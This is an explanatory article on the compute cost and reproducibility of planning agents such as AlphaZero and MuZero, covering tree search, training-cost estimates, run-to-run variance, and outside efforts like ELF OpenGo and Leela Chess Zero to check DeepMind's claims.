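# Compute Cost, Reproducibility and Independent Checking of Planning Agents such as MuZero

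## What planning agents are and what it takes to check a claim about one

A planning agent is a program that chooses its actions by working out the consequences of possible action sequences. The best-known examples are AlphaZero (2017) and MuZero (2019), both from DeepMind, Google's AI research company. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. MuZero also learned Atari video games, and it planned without being given the rules. Training them took far more computing than most outside researchers could afford. Whether anyone else can check a claim about such an agent depends partly on that cost and partly on whether they can get the code, the trained network or the developer's permission.

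Both agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. At each step the agent observes a state (such as a chess position or a video-game screen), takes an action and receives a reward. In chess the reward comes only at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A policy assigns a probability to each action in a state, and a state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. A good estimate of value lets the agent tell a strong move from a weak one without waiting for the game to finish.

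### How tree search works

Looking ahead improves those estimates, but the number of continuations grows exponentially with depth, and no program can try them all in chess or Go. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples the tree of possible futures and spends more effort on promising branches. It has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) illustrates the problem with two slot machines. One pays $10 with probability 0.1, the other $1,000 with probability 0.002. After 50 tries on each, probably only the first has paid anything, yet the second pays twice as much per play on average.

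One pass down the tree is a simulation, and it has three phases. In selection, the program starts from the current position, the root, and keeps following the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. *AlphaViT* (2024) gives a simple form of the score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far after move a, and P(a) is the probability the neural network initially gave that move. N is the number of visits to the position, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried move a, and c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. In expansion, the program adds the new position to the tree and calls the network, which returns the position's value and a probability for each move. In backup, the program carries that value back up the path, adding one to each visit count and recomputing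 each average.

As an example, a one-player puzzle has two opening moves, A and B. Values lie between 0 and 1, and c = 1. The network evaluates the root and assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. This evaluation counts as the root's first visit, and untried moves start with an average value of 0.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Path | Value of new position | A afterwards | B afterwards |
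|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A | 0.3 | 1 visit, average 0.30 | no visits |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.57 | A, then a move below it | 0.1 | 2 visits, average 0.20 | no visits |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.69 | B | 0.8 | 2 visits, average 0.20 | 1 visit, average 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1.20 | B, then a move below it | 0.7 | 2 visits, average 0.20 | 2 visits, average 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.05 | B, then two moves below it | 0.9 | 2 visits, average 0.20 | 3 visits, average 0.80 |

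In simulation 2, for instance, A scores 0.30 + 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 0.72. The low value found below A then reduces its average while B's exploration bonus grows, so simulation 3 tries B and finds a higher value. After five simulations, B has three visits and A has two, so the program plays B. A's share of the visits is 0.4 and B's is 0.6, the reverse of the network's initial estimate. Choosing the move takes six network calls, one for the root and one for each simulation. The procedure is the same with two players, except that the value changes sign at each level because one player's gain is the other's loss.

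### Learning from the search, with and without the rules

AlphaZero trains its network on the results of its own searches. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the network starts with random weights (the trained numbers inside it) and plays both sides of every game, a procedure known as self-play. For each position the program stores the search's visit shares, π, and the final result of the game, z. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

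(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights, where v is the network's predicted result and p its move probabilities. The first term pulls the value estimate towards what happened, and the second pulls the network's first guess towards what the search concluded. In the puzzle above, training would push the network from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.4 and 0.6. The next search then starts from a better guess. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), this is what drives the improvement: because the program searches while it plays, the new games are slightly better than the ones the network last learned from.

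MuZero keeps this loop but replaces the rules with a learned model, a neural network that predicts what follows from an action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with three parts. A representation function turns recent observations into an array of numbers, the hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function gives a policy and a value for any hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does for a board. During training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, runs the model five steps forward using the actions that were played, and adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards, values and policies match the recorded ones.

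That training only requires a hidden state to support good predictions. The state doesn't have to resemble the board or the screen, so a person cannot simply read MuZero's plan as a series of future positions.

MuZero plans "without the rules" only in a somewhat narrow sense. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to compute the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search does all of this with the learned model, except that the program still receives the list of legal moves for the real position at the root. The games it learns from also come from an environment that enforces the rules.

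### Why search makes training expensive

To generate the training games, the program makes roughly this many network calls:

games × moves per game × simulations per move

Suppose a student trains a Connect Four agent on 10,000 games of 30 moves each, with 100 simulations per move. That requires 30 million neural network calls, which a graphics card that handles 10,000 calls a second would finish in 50 minutes. Without search, at one call per move, the same games would take 30 seconds.

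AlphaZero's chess training used 44 million games and 800 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues do not give an average game length, but it can be estimated from their other figures. Each search took 40 milliseconds, and 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs (chips built for neural networks) generated games for about nine hours. If each search ran on one chip and no chip was idle, the chips made about 4 billion moves, or 92 per game counting both sides. The formula then gives a little over 3 trillion calls, which would have taken one such chip about five years.

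Dollar estimates are less reliable. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, puts the cost of training AlphaZero in the tens of millions but shows no derivation. The chess run took nine hours on 5,000 chips, or 45,000 chip-hours, so even ten million dollars would mean more than $200 per chip-hour, many times the price of renting a chip. The figure cannot be the cost of one chess run, though it might be closer to the cost of a whole research project.

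The formula is approximate because it leaves out the work of updating the weights and counts a network call even for simulations that reach the end of a game, which AlphaZero scores from the rules. But the proportionality holds in practice. *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) compares agents that search during training with one that searches only when tested. Training with 1,000 search iterations per move took 16 times as long as training the test-time-only agent, and 10,000 iterations took 153 times as long, so ten times the search took nearly ten times as long.

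It is an open question how much of this search is necessary. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained agents that look only one move ahead. These agents needed at most 7 network calls per decision in Connect Four and 49 in Hex on a 7×7 board, against 512 for the strongest AlphaZero-style agent in the study. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so the researchers could measure errors exactly, and they found that the one-move agents learned more accurate values. In direct play, the one-move agents won clearly at Hex and lost narrowly at Connect Four. They remained weaker than an opponent that searched in Othello and 9×9 Go, and the study did not test chess or full-size Go. Some of the computation used in training may therefore be a design choice, at least in small games, but this does not help someone who wants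 to confirm what AlphaZero itself did.

### Six ways to check a claim

Reproduction means getting the same result from the original code and settings. Replication means getting the same result from an independent implementation and a new training run. External evaluation means having a finished system tested by people outside the organisation that built it.

Papers define "reproducibility" and "replicability" differently, so the same word in two papers may describe very different amounts of work. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "replicability" only when a team writes its own code, while *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) counts a re-implementation as "independent reproducibility".

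The table runs roughly from the least demanding check to the most demanding.

| Way of checking | What it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | The paper | Whether the figures agree and the conclusions follow from them |
| Checking the output | Published games, proofs or programs, and a means of verifying them | That these particular outputs are correct or strong |
| Testing the finished system | A copy or permission to use it, and some test-time compute (computation at the time of use) | How it performs on tests that outsiders choose |
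| Studying its weights | The weights and usually modest compute | What the network has learned, and how much of the skill comes from search |
| Rerunning the code | Code, settings and the full training compute | That the recipe gives the result, and how far runs differ |
| Re-implementing and retraining | A complete description, much programming and the full training compute | That the method works apart from its authors' code |

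A reader can check some published figures against each other. The estimate of 92 moves per game is one such check, and it is a plausible length for chess. This method cannot reveal a figure that is wrong but consistent with the others. Silver and colleagues also printed ten of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish, then a leading conventional chess program, and anyone with a chess engine can analyze them. The games show strong play, but they are weak evidence about how AlphaZero usually plays because DeepMind picked them.

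Outsiders who test the finished system can choose the conditions, which can strongly affect the result. In AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish, DeepMind gave Stockfish a fixed minute per move and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. One of Stockfish's developers objected that both settings weakened it. DeepMind then played a new match under conditions closer to a tournament's. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the 2018 journal paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. This answered much of the objection, but DeepMind still ran both programs.

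Tests of this kind require only black-box access, in which the tester supplies inputs and sees outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this much, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that they need more. It uses "white-box" for access that includes the weights and the ability to train the model further, and "outside-the-box" for access to information about how developers built and deployed the system. Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a company that uses someone else's model and has the logs and prompts but not the weights.

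Outsiders cannot rerun the code if the developers publish only pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a computer cannot run. DeepMind released pseudocode for both AlphaZero and MuZero. It also repeated some of its own training. All the independent AlphaZero runs reached similar strength, and Schrittwieser and colleagues show ten runs of MuZero on each of five Atari games. These repeats show how much the results vary with the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They cannot reveal an error in the code, because every run shares it.

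A new implementation can expose a false claim. Writing one requires nobody's permission, so a checker who can pay for the computing can test a method even if its developer releases nothing. Reproducing the result is strong evidence for the method. A failure is harder to interpret, since the cause may be a false claim, a detail missing from the paper, a bug in the new code or too little training.

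### Claims that bear on safety

A safety-relevant capability claim is a statement about what a system can or cannot do that is relevant to how dangerous it is or how far people can trust it. There are several such claims about planning agents, and they require different checks.

One such claim is that an agent has superhuman strength. DeepMind described AlphaZero as the "strongest player in history" in each of its three games. The claim matters for safety because people who cannot match a system's play will often be unable to judge its moves. Checking it requires only testing the finished system, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training. AlphaZero played its matches on a single machine. However, DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders could not test it no matter how much computing power they had. A system with a winning record may also still make rare, severe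 mistakes that ordinary opponents never provoke.

The claim that an agent plans without being given the rules is about what was built into it. If the claim is true, a program may be able to plan in settings for which nobody has written a simulator, and developers can no longer count on the lack of a simulator to limit where planning agents work. Playing against the finished agent cannot verify the claim, because an agent with the rules built in might make the same moves. A checker has to read the agent's code or rebuild it from the description.

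The third example is learning from very little data, which matters because an agent that picks up a skill quickly gives people less time to notice and respond. Schrittwieser and colleagues claim this for MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that searches old positions again with its newest network and so gets more training from each game. It used 200 million frames per Atari game, compared with 20 billion for the standard version, though 200 million frames is still more than five weeks of continuous play at 60 frames a second. Reanalyze saves game experience but not computing, because each repeated search needs its own network calls. The finished agent and its weights would not show how many frames it had seen, so an outsider has to either trust the developer's records or train the agent again.

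## MuZero and the estimate of two months per run

DeepMind described MuZero in a preprint in November 2019 and in the journal *Nature* in December 2020. Neither version came with code that an outsider could run. In 2020 a paper on a rival agent, DreamerV2, estimated that training MuZero on a single Atari game would take more than two months on one graphics card (GPU). The estimate is reasonable for GPUs of the time, though the exact figure depends on how one converts time on Google's chips into GPU time. The lack of released networks was also an obstacle, because with the trained networks outsiders could have checked the Atari scores using less than 1% of the computing used in training.

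### What DeepMind claimed and released

Atari scores are hard to compare across games, so researchers usually rescale them:

normalised score = (agent − random play) / (human tester − random play)

Random play therefore scores 0% and the human tester scores 100%. Over 57 games, Schrittwieser and colleagues report a median of 2,041% and a mean of 4,999% for MuZero. The previous best agent, R2D2, which learns without a model or search, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. MuZero Reanalyze, the variant that learns from 200 million frames per game, reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent with the same amount of experience.

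Despite these averages, MuZero scored below the human tester in six games, and it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. In matches that DeepMind ran itself, MuZero's rating equalled AlphaZero's at chess and shogi and was slightly higher at Go. Both programs used 800 simulations per move.

The headline scores did not change between the preprint and the *Nature* paper, but the journal version added standard deviations and a test with "sticky actions", in which the emulator ignores a quarter of the agent's choices and repeats the previous action. This makes it harder for an agent to do well by memorising a fixed sequence of moves, which could work in the ordinary Atari emulator because it is deterministic. Schrittwieser and colleagues made five runs of this test, all on Ms. Pac-Man.

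Besides the pseudocode, DeepMind released the data behind the figures and tables and a written description of the network and its settings. The code availability statement in *Nature* also links to the environments MuZero played in (the Atari emulator and open-source versions of Go and chess), but not to the agent itself. *MuZero Intuition* (2020), a plain-language explanation by a co-author, refers readers to the paper for the details. DeepMind had also filed a Greek patent covering the algorithm in January 2020.

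DeepMind does not appear to have since released the original training code or any trained weights. For Stochastic MuZero, a later version for environments that involve chance, it again released pseudocode, which the GitHub user Mononofu posted as *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (2022).

### What a replicator has to rebuild

A replicator has to write MuZero's three functions, the search that uses them and the training procedure. In symbols, the functions are:

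s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero uses a representation function h, a dynamics function g and a prediction function f. Here o stands for an observation, s for a hidden state, a for an action, r for a predicted reward, p for the move probabilities and v for the value. Each simulation in the search calls g and f at most once each.

For Atari, h receives the last 32 colour frames, at 96×96 pixels, and the 32 actions that led to them. It reduces these to a 6×6 grid with 256 numbers at each point. The dynamics function then processes that grid with 16 residual blocks, each of which adds the output of two network layers to their input.

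For each five-step stretch of recorded play, starting at a moment t, training reduces this total:

loss = Σₖ₌₀…₅ policy error(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + Σₖ₌₀…₅ value error(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + Σₖ₌₁…₅ reward error(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

Here π stands for the visit shares from the search, u for the reward the game actually gave, and z for the value target. The last term is a small penalty on large weights θ. In board games z is simply the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there MuZero adds up the next ten rewards and then relies on its own later search:

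zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

The discount γ is 0.997, and ν is the value the search estimated ten steps later. This estimate has a weight of 0.97 in the target, which means that much of what the network learns to predict is its own output after a search. A bug in the search would therefore corrupt the training data as well as the choice of moves.

A replicator also needs many smaller details. For instance, the Atari network outputs a value as probabilities over the whole numbers from −300 to 300. To make the training target, the program compresses a positive value x to √(x + 1) − 1 + 0.001x and splits the result between the two nearest whole numbers. A target of 15 becomes 3.015, so the network learns to put 98.5% of the probability on 3 and 1.5% on 4. Other details include the rules for choosing which recorded moments to train on, for scaling the gradients (the adjustments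 to the network's weights), and for making play less random as training proceeds.

The published equations contain slips that a careful programmer would catch. The preprint starts the reward sum at k = 0, where there is no predicted reward to compare because the dynamics function has not yet run. The *Nature* version starts it at k = 1. Both versions print the policy error as π · log p, without the minus sign in AlphaZero's formula. Code that followed this literally would train the network to avoid the moves the search preferred.

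A less obvious problem is that the reported sampling figures for Reanalyze don't seem to agree. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that it drew 2 training samples per recorded state, compared with 0.1 for standard MuZero. They also report a million updates and give the size of an Atari update as 1,024 samples, which makes about a billion samples in total. Reanalyze's 200 million frames contain only 50 million decisions, so by these figures it drew about 20 samples per state. The same calculation for standard MuZero gives 0.2. The explanation may be simple, such as a different update size or a different way of counting states, but a replicator might have to find it by trial and error, and each full-scale trial is expensive.

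### The cost of one Atari run

For each Atari game, MuZero used 8 of Google's third-generation TPUs for training and 32 for self-play (playing the game to produce data). A run took 12 hours, which comes to 480 TPU-hours, or 20 TPU-days. One run on each of the 57 games comes to 1,140 TPU-days.

The main results table gives training times but not hardware, so a reader could easily underestimate how much compute MuZero used. It lists 12 hours for MuZero, 5 days for R2D2 and 10 days for an older agent called Rainbow. Rainbow ran on a single GPU, while MuZero's chip counts appear only in an appendix.

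Search accounted for most of the computation. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames and chose an action every fourth frame, so it made 5 billion decisions. Each decision used 50 simulations, for a total of 250 billion calls to the learned model. Reanalyze played a hundredth as many frames, but it searched old positions again for 80% of its training samples. If each of those samples needed a new search at all six of its positions, the total is about 246 billion calls, which would explain why it also took 12 hours.

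The board games used far more hardware, with 16 TPUs for training and 1,000 for self-play per game. The preprint does not give the length of these runs, so the total can't be calculated from it. Each day of such a run would use 1,016 TPU-days, about as much as 51 Atari runs.

Converting these figures to GPUs requires knowing what "one TPU" means. Google rented out third-generation TPUs as boards with four chips, and each chip had two cores. Researchers use "TPU" for both the board and the chip, sometimes in the same paper. *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents* (Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues, 2021) describes a MuZero agent trained to refine web searches. The main text lists the hardware as four second-generation TPUs, while the appendix lists one TPU with eight cores. Both descriptions probably refer to the same board.

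MuZero's 20 TPU-days were almost certainly board-days, equal to 80 days on a single TPU chip. In the published network, one call to the dynamics function passes a 6×6 grid through 32 layers, which takes about 1.36 billion arithmetic operations, so the 250 billion calls needed about 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations. In 12 hours, 32 single chips running at peak speed could have done at most about half of that, while 32 boards could have done all of it at a little over half their peak speed.

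### Testing the two-month estimate

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) gave the two-month figure in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, which introduced DreamerV2. They wrote that MuZero's implementation was not public and that training one agent would take over two months on a GPU, which made it impractical for most research groups. They listed MuZero at 80 accelerator-days and DreamerV2 at 10.

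Their main text does not show how they reached 80, but the number equals 40 boards × 4 chips per board × half a day. If one TPU chip does about as much work as one GPU, 80 chip-days are about 80 GPU-days, or a little over two and a half months on one GPU.

Hafner and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and a high estimate of MuZero's compute helped their case. But the team came from Google Research, DeepMind and the University of Toronto, and one of them, Timothy Lillicrap, was also an author of the MuZero paper. Their statement that the code was unavailable therefore came partly from someone well placed to know.

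Another DeepMind paper, *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020), implies a higher estimate. It treats MuZero's 8 training TPUs as roughly equal to 64 V100s, the NVIDIA GPU that DreamerV2 used. At eight V100s per TPU, 20 TPU-days become 160 V100-days, or more than five months on one V100. The paper does not explain the ratio, which may come from counting each of a TPU board's eight cores as one GPU.

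A third method is to compare the makers' peak speeds. Google rated the third-generation board at 420 trillion operations a second, and NVIDIA rates the V100 at 125 trillion, so one board equals about 3.4 V100s. The table uses all three conversions and extends them to two newer NVIDIA chips, the H100 (about 990 trillion operations a second) and the B200 (about 2,250 trillion), assuming that running time falls in proportion to peak speed.

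| Conversion | Days on one V100 | Days on one H100 | Days on one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speeds: one board = 3.4 V100s | 67 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| One TPU chip = one V100 | 80 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Grill and colleagues: one TPU = eight V100s | 160 | 20 | 9 |

All three conversions give more than two months on a V100. The operation count gives a similar answer without any conversion between chips. A V100 running at peak speed would need 31 days for the 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations of self-play, but real programs rarely reach peak speed. At half that speed, self-play would take 63 days, not counting the time to update the weights. The estimate in the DreamerV2 paper was therefore fair, and possibly too low.

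The estimated times for newer chips are more optimistic. MuZero's hidden states are small, so a program has to process a great many of them at once to keep a fast GPU busy. To finish 20 billion frames in four to nine days, the Atari emulator would also have to produce roughly 26,000 to 60,000 frames a second, which means running many copies of the game on ordinary processors. Even so, a server with eight B200s might complete one run on each of the 57 games in one to two months, whereas a single V100 would have needed between 10 and 25 years.

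DreamerV2 needed much less compute than MuZero, and outsiders could download its code and run it in 10 days on one GPU. Doing so tested the claim that an agent can learn Atari well inside a learned model, but it didn't check MuZero's own scores. DreamerV2 learns a model that also reconstructs the screen, and it trains its policy on sequences generated by that model, without a tree search. Its median score was 215% after 200 million frames, compared with 731% for MuZero Reanalyze. The comparison is loose because Hafner and colleagues used 55 games with sticky actions, while the MuZero score comes from 57 games without them.

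### How much the runs differ

DeepMind trained MuZero ten times on each of five games, and the results varied widely between runs, so a researcher who could afford one run would still have trouble interpreting it. The table compares these results with the scores in the main results. The standard deviation measures how far individual runs typically fell from the average.

| Game | Average of ten runs | Standard deviation between runs | MuZero's score in the main results | R2D2's score |
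|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 747 | 230 | 864 | 838 |
| Gravitar | 10,339 | 4,790 | 6,683 | 15,681 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 210,060 | 15,521 | 243,401 | 42,282 |
| Q\*bert | 237,394 | 193,266 | 72,276 | 408,850 |
| Seaquest | 806,234 | 330,129 | 999,977 | 999,997 |

In Q\*bert, the average of the ten runs is more than three times the score in the main results. In Breakout, MuZero scores slightly higher than R2D2 in the main results, but its ten-run average is lower than R2D2's score. Ms. Pac-Man is the only one of the five games in which MuZero's lead is much larger than the variation between runs.

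Schrittwieser and colleagues do not state how many training runs produced each score in the main results. Each score is an average over 1,000 evaluation games, and the spread of those games suggests a single run. In Q\*bert the 1,000 games have a standard deviation of only 845. If they had come from several agents as different as the ten in the repeatability test, the spread would almost certainly have been far larger. The same table gives Q\*bert a standard error of 27 points, which describes how precisely DeepMind measured one trained agent and is almost no help in predicting what a new training run would score.

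This also affects the headline comparison with R2D2. MuZero's median across the 57 games is the score of the middle game, River Raid, at 2,041%. If the ten-run averages replace the main scores for the five repeated games, Seaquest drops below River Raid and the median becomes 1,976%, the score for Double Dunk. MuZero still beats R2D2's 1,921%, but its lead falls by more than half. The other 52 games have no published repeats, so nobody outside DeepMind can tell whether MuZero would still lead if all 57 were repeated.

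Hafner and colleagues object to the median for a different reason. Almost half the games could have a score of zero without changing it, so it shows little about an agent's reliability. They prefer to measure each game's score against the human world record, cap the result at 100% and take the average. With this method, failing at a game like Montezuma's Revenge lowers the average, and an enormous score in another game cannot make up for it.

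Repeating runs also takes a lot of compute. If the 50 repeat runs used the standard setup, they took 1,000 TPU-days, nearly as much as one run on each of the 57 games. A replicator would need about 17 runs to estimate MuZero's average score at Q\*bert with a standard error of 20%, which would take between 3 and 7.5 GPU-years on V100s. A single run could score 70,000 or 400,000 and still be consistent with DeepMind's results.

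### Smaller versions inside Google

Researchers at DeepMind and Google also worked with reduced versions of MuZero. Grill and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, used a scaled-down MuZero to test an improvement to the search, partly because of the computing available to them. Their dynamics function had 5 residual blocks instead of 16, and the network received 4 past frames instead of 32. They trained it on 4 or 8 V100 GPUs, with 512 CPU processes per GPU playing the game. This was enough to compare two versions of the search under equal conditions, with six to eight runs per game, but they did not try to reproduce the published scores.

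Adolphs and colleagues, of Google Research and ETH Zurich, went further towards a public replication by writing and releasing a new implementation based on DeepMind's pseudocode. Its README lists tic-tac-toe and Atari among the environments. They tuned it on these games with a single TPU so that others could repeat the training without large resources. They did not try to match MuZero's results on Atari and the board games, because that would have taken much more computing and time and was outside the scope of their project.

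Their code release removed only one of the two obstacles that the DreamerV2 paper mentions together. It gave outsiders a working implementation, but reproducing the published scores still took as much computation as before. Their choice is also weak evidence about whether the scores are right, since they never ran the full-scale test.

A smaller experiment could still test part of the claim, namely whether a program can learn a useful model and plan with it. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero learned to play Ms. Pac-Man reasonably well with only 6 simulations per move during training, though it scored much higher with more. At 6 simulations, the same number of frames would need 30 billion model calls instead of 250 billion. Later teams built versions of MuZero that need much less compute, and others studied what its learned model predicts. Such experiments cannot confirm the full-size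 agent's score of 2,041%.

With the trained weights, outsiders could have checked that score using little compute. DeepMind tested each Atari agent on 1,000 games of at most 108,000 frames. With an action every fourth frame and 50 simulations per action, the test needs at most 1.35 billion model calls, about 0.5% of the number used in self-play. Even if a training run takes 160 days on a V100, the test would take about a day. An outsider with one GPU could have checked the scores reported in *Nature*, tried the agents with sticky actions on every game and looked for situations in which they fail. They would have needed the full training compute only to find out how much a new training run would differ.

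## Three efforts to repeat AlphaZero

AlphaZero was as hard to check as MuZero. DeepMind did not release the code or the trained networks, and a full training run used 5,000 specialised chips. Outsiders had still rebuilt it by early 2019. Facebook used 2,000 GPUs, a group of Go enthusiasts used Google's cloud computers, and volunteers lent their machines to two projects, Leela Zero for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess. Their programs became some of the strongest in the world, so the method works outside DeepMind. But all of them had to guess at details missing from DeepMind's papers, and some wrong guesses went uncorrected for about a year.

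### What DeepMind disclosed

DeepMind introduced the method in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, and extended it to chess and shogi that December in the AlphaZero preprint. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind reported the hardware that updated the network (64 GPUs) but not the number of machines that played the training games, which required most of the computation. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) therefore lists the total compute as unknown. The AlphaZero preprint gave both figures, with 5,000 TPUs playing the games and 64 second-generation TPUs training the networks.

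The journal version, published a year later, changed some of these figures. It lists 16 training TPUs instead of 64 and 13 days for the Go run instead of 34 hours, although both versions report 700,000 updates to the network. The 13-day figure probably comes from a much larger run. At the preprint's 200 milliseconds per search, 5,000 chips would make about 3 billion moves in 34 hours, or 146 for each of the 21 million games, which is plausible for Go if players resign lost positions. In 13 days they would make 28 billion, or about 1,300 per game. AlphaZero's Go training therefore used about 7,000 TPU-days by the preprint's figures or 65,000 by the journal's. The chess run took nine hours in both versions, or just under 1,900 TPU-days.

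The number of games per update matters to a replicator because it affects how well the network learns. Tian and colleagues compared their 13 games per update with 30 for AlphaZero. The figure of 30 matches the AlphaZero preprint (21 million games and 700,000 updates), but AlphaZero's 13-day run probably had a ratio several times higher.

The replicators started without even pseudocode, which DeepMind released only with the journal paper in December 2018. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) noted that the paper came after a wait of nearly a year and included clarifications and corrections. DeepMind later published a working reimplementation of AlphaZero in OpenSpiel, its open-source library of games, as Birchfield pointed out on a chess-programming forum in *Deepmind releases AlphaZero code*. This is new code, not the program that produced the published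 results.

### The match against Stockfish

AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games in its first chess match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Critics reasonably objected that Stockfish had a fixed minute per move and only one gigabyte of memory. Chess programs normally save time on easy moves to use on hard ones. They also store the positions they have analysed to avoid repeating the work, and one gigabyte holds roughly 100 million of Stockfish's entries. Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, so it would have had to overwrite much of that store many times during a single move.

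For the 2018 match, DeepMind gave each program three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading tournament for chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6, scoring 57% of the points, compared with 64% in the first match. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, its advantage fell from 100 points to about 52. The critics were probably right that the original conditions exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage, although DeepMind may also have used a different trained network in the second match.

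AlphaZero still won clearly, and Silver and colleagues tested several other objections. AlphaZero beat a newer development version of Stockfish, a variant with a strong opening book, and the standard version in games that started from common human openings and from the TCEC's own starting positions. It won even when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

The argument continued because nobody outside DeepMind could set the match conditions. In *Alphazero news*, jp and matthewlai (2018) were still debating the choice of openings a week after the paper came out. One side held that a real opponent would steer AlphaZero into positions it handled badly. Stockfish 10 had appeared by then, but outsiders could not play it against AlphaZero, so the best they could do was use Leela Chess Zero as a stand-in. Elsewhere in the same thread, Laskos, Damir and matthewlai (2018) discussed such a comparison.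 On Laskos's computer, Leela beat Stockfish 8 heavily but lost slightly to Stockfish 10, and Laskos guessed that AlphaZero would also be somewhat weaker than Stockfish 10.

### ELF OpenGo

Facebook's AI researchers started work on a Go program in early 2018 and released its code and trained network that May. Tian and Zitnick (2018) reported in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that it had won all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 players. The team later extended the record to 20–0, with five games against each player. The program used a single V100 GPU and 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 simulations. The professionals had unlimited time and would have received a bonus for winning.

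Twenty straight wins are strong evidence of superhuman play, though they are consistent with a loss rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. The wins came from a prototype that Facebook could not have trained again, because Tian and colleagues changed the code during training. They describe the result as not reproducible. They then trained a new network from scratch, keeping the code unchanged during training. Tian's slides, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, list this as a separate stage of the project, "Reproduce our own progress!"

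The final network never played the professionals. Tian and colleagues infer that it is superhuman because it is about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype, which corresponds to scoring roughly 70% against it. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since two programs trained in similar ways may share weaknesses that a different opponent would exploit.

Reports of the training time differ partly because there were two networks. All the figures refer to 2,000 GPUs.

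| Figure | What it counts | V100-days |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Time for the final training run to reach superhuman play | 18,000 |
| Two weeks | Training time reported for the prototype in May 2018, and a rounded figure for the system in Tian's slides | 28,000 |
| About 16 days | The whole final run of 1.5 million updates | 32,000 |

The two-week figure for the prototype comes from Uberdude's forum summary of the release, in *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*. Some accounts give 15 days, which most likely refers to the whole final run. Nine days cannot be the full run, given the number of games played. Each GPU produced roughly one move a second, so 2,000 of them would make 2.8 billion moves in 16 days, or about 138 for each of the 20 million training games. Nine days would allow only 78 moves per game, too few for an average game of Go.

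Tian and colleagues also list details they could not find in DeepMind's papers. Neither paper gave c, the exploration constant in the search formula. The AlphaZero paper did not specify how many recent games to keep for training, so Tian's team used AlphaGo Zero's figure of 500,000. Both papers omitted the size of the "virtual loss", a temporary penalty that steers other parts of the program away from a move one part is already exploring. It was also unclear whether the network should learn from the full visit shares throughout the game or switch late in the game to learning only from the most-visited move.

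The team trained and tested altered versions to find out which of these gaps mattered. In shortened training runs, a c of 1.5 was clearly better than 0.5 or 5. In the finished prototype, a virtual loss of 0.5 did as well as the default of 1, but 0.1 won only 22% of games against the default. The team also trained a small network for 12 hours with each of the two DeepMind methods. The one trained with AlphaZero's method won 100–0. They suggest this was mainly because AlphaGo Zero's method repeatedly stops to test whether a new network is better than the old one. These results apply to ELF OpenGo's code and hardware, and they don't show what DeepMind used.

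Because they had the weights and the search code, the researchers could also look for weaknesses. They collected 100 positions featuring "ladders", long forced chases across the board that human beginners learn early. The network got better and worse at handling ladders during training, and it still made mistakes at the end, even with four times as many simulations. A ladder has only one correct continuation at each step, so a search that samples many branches can easily miss it.

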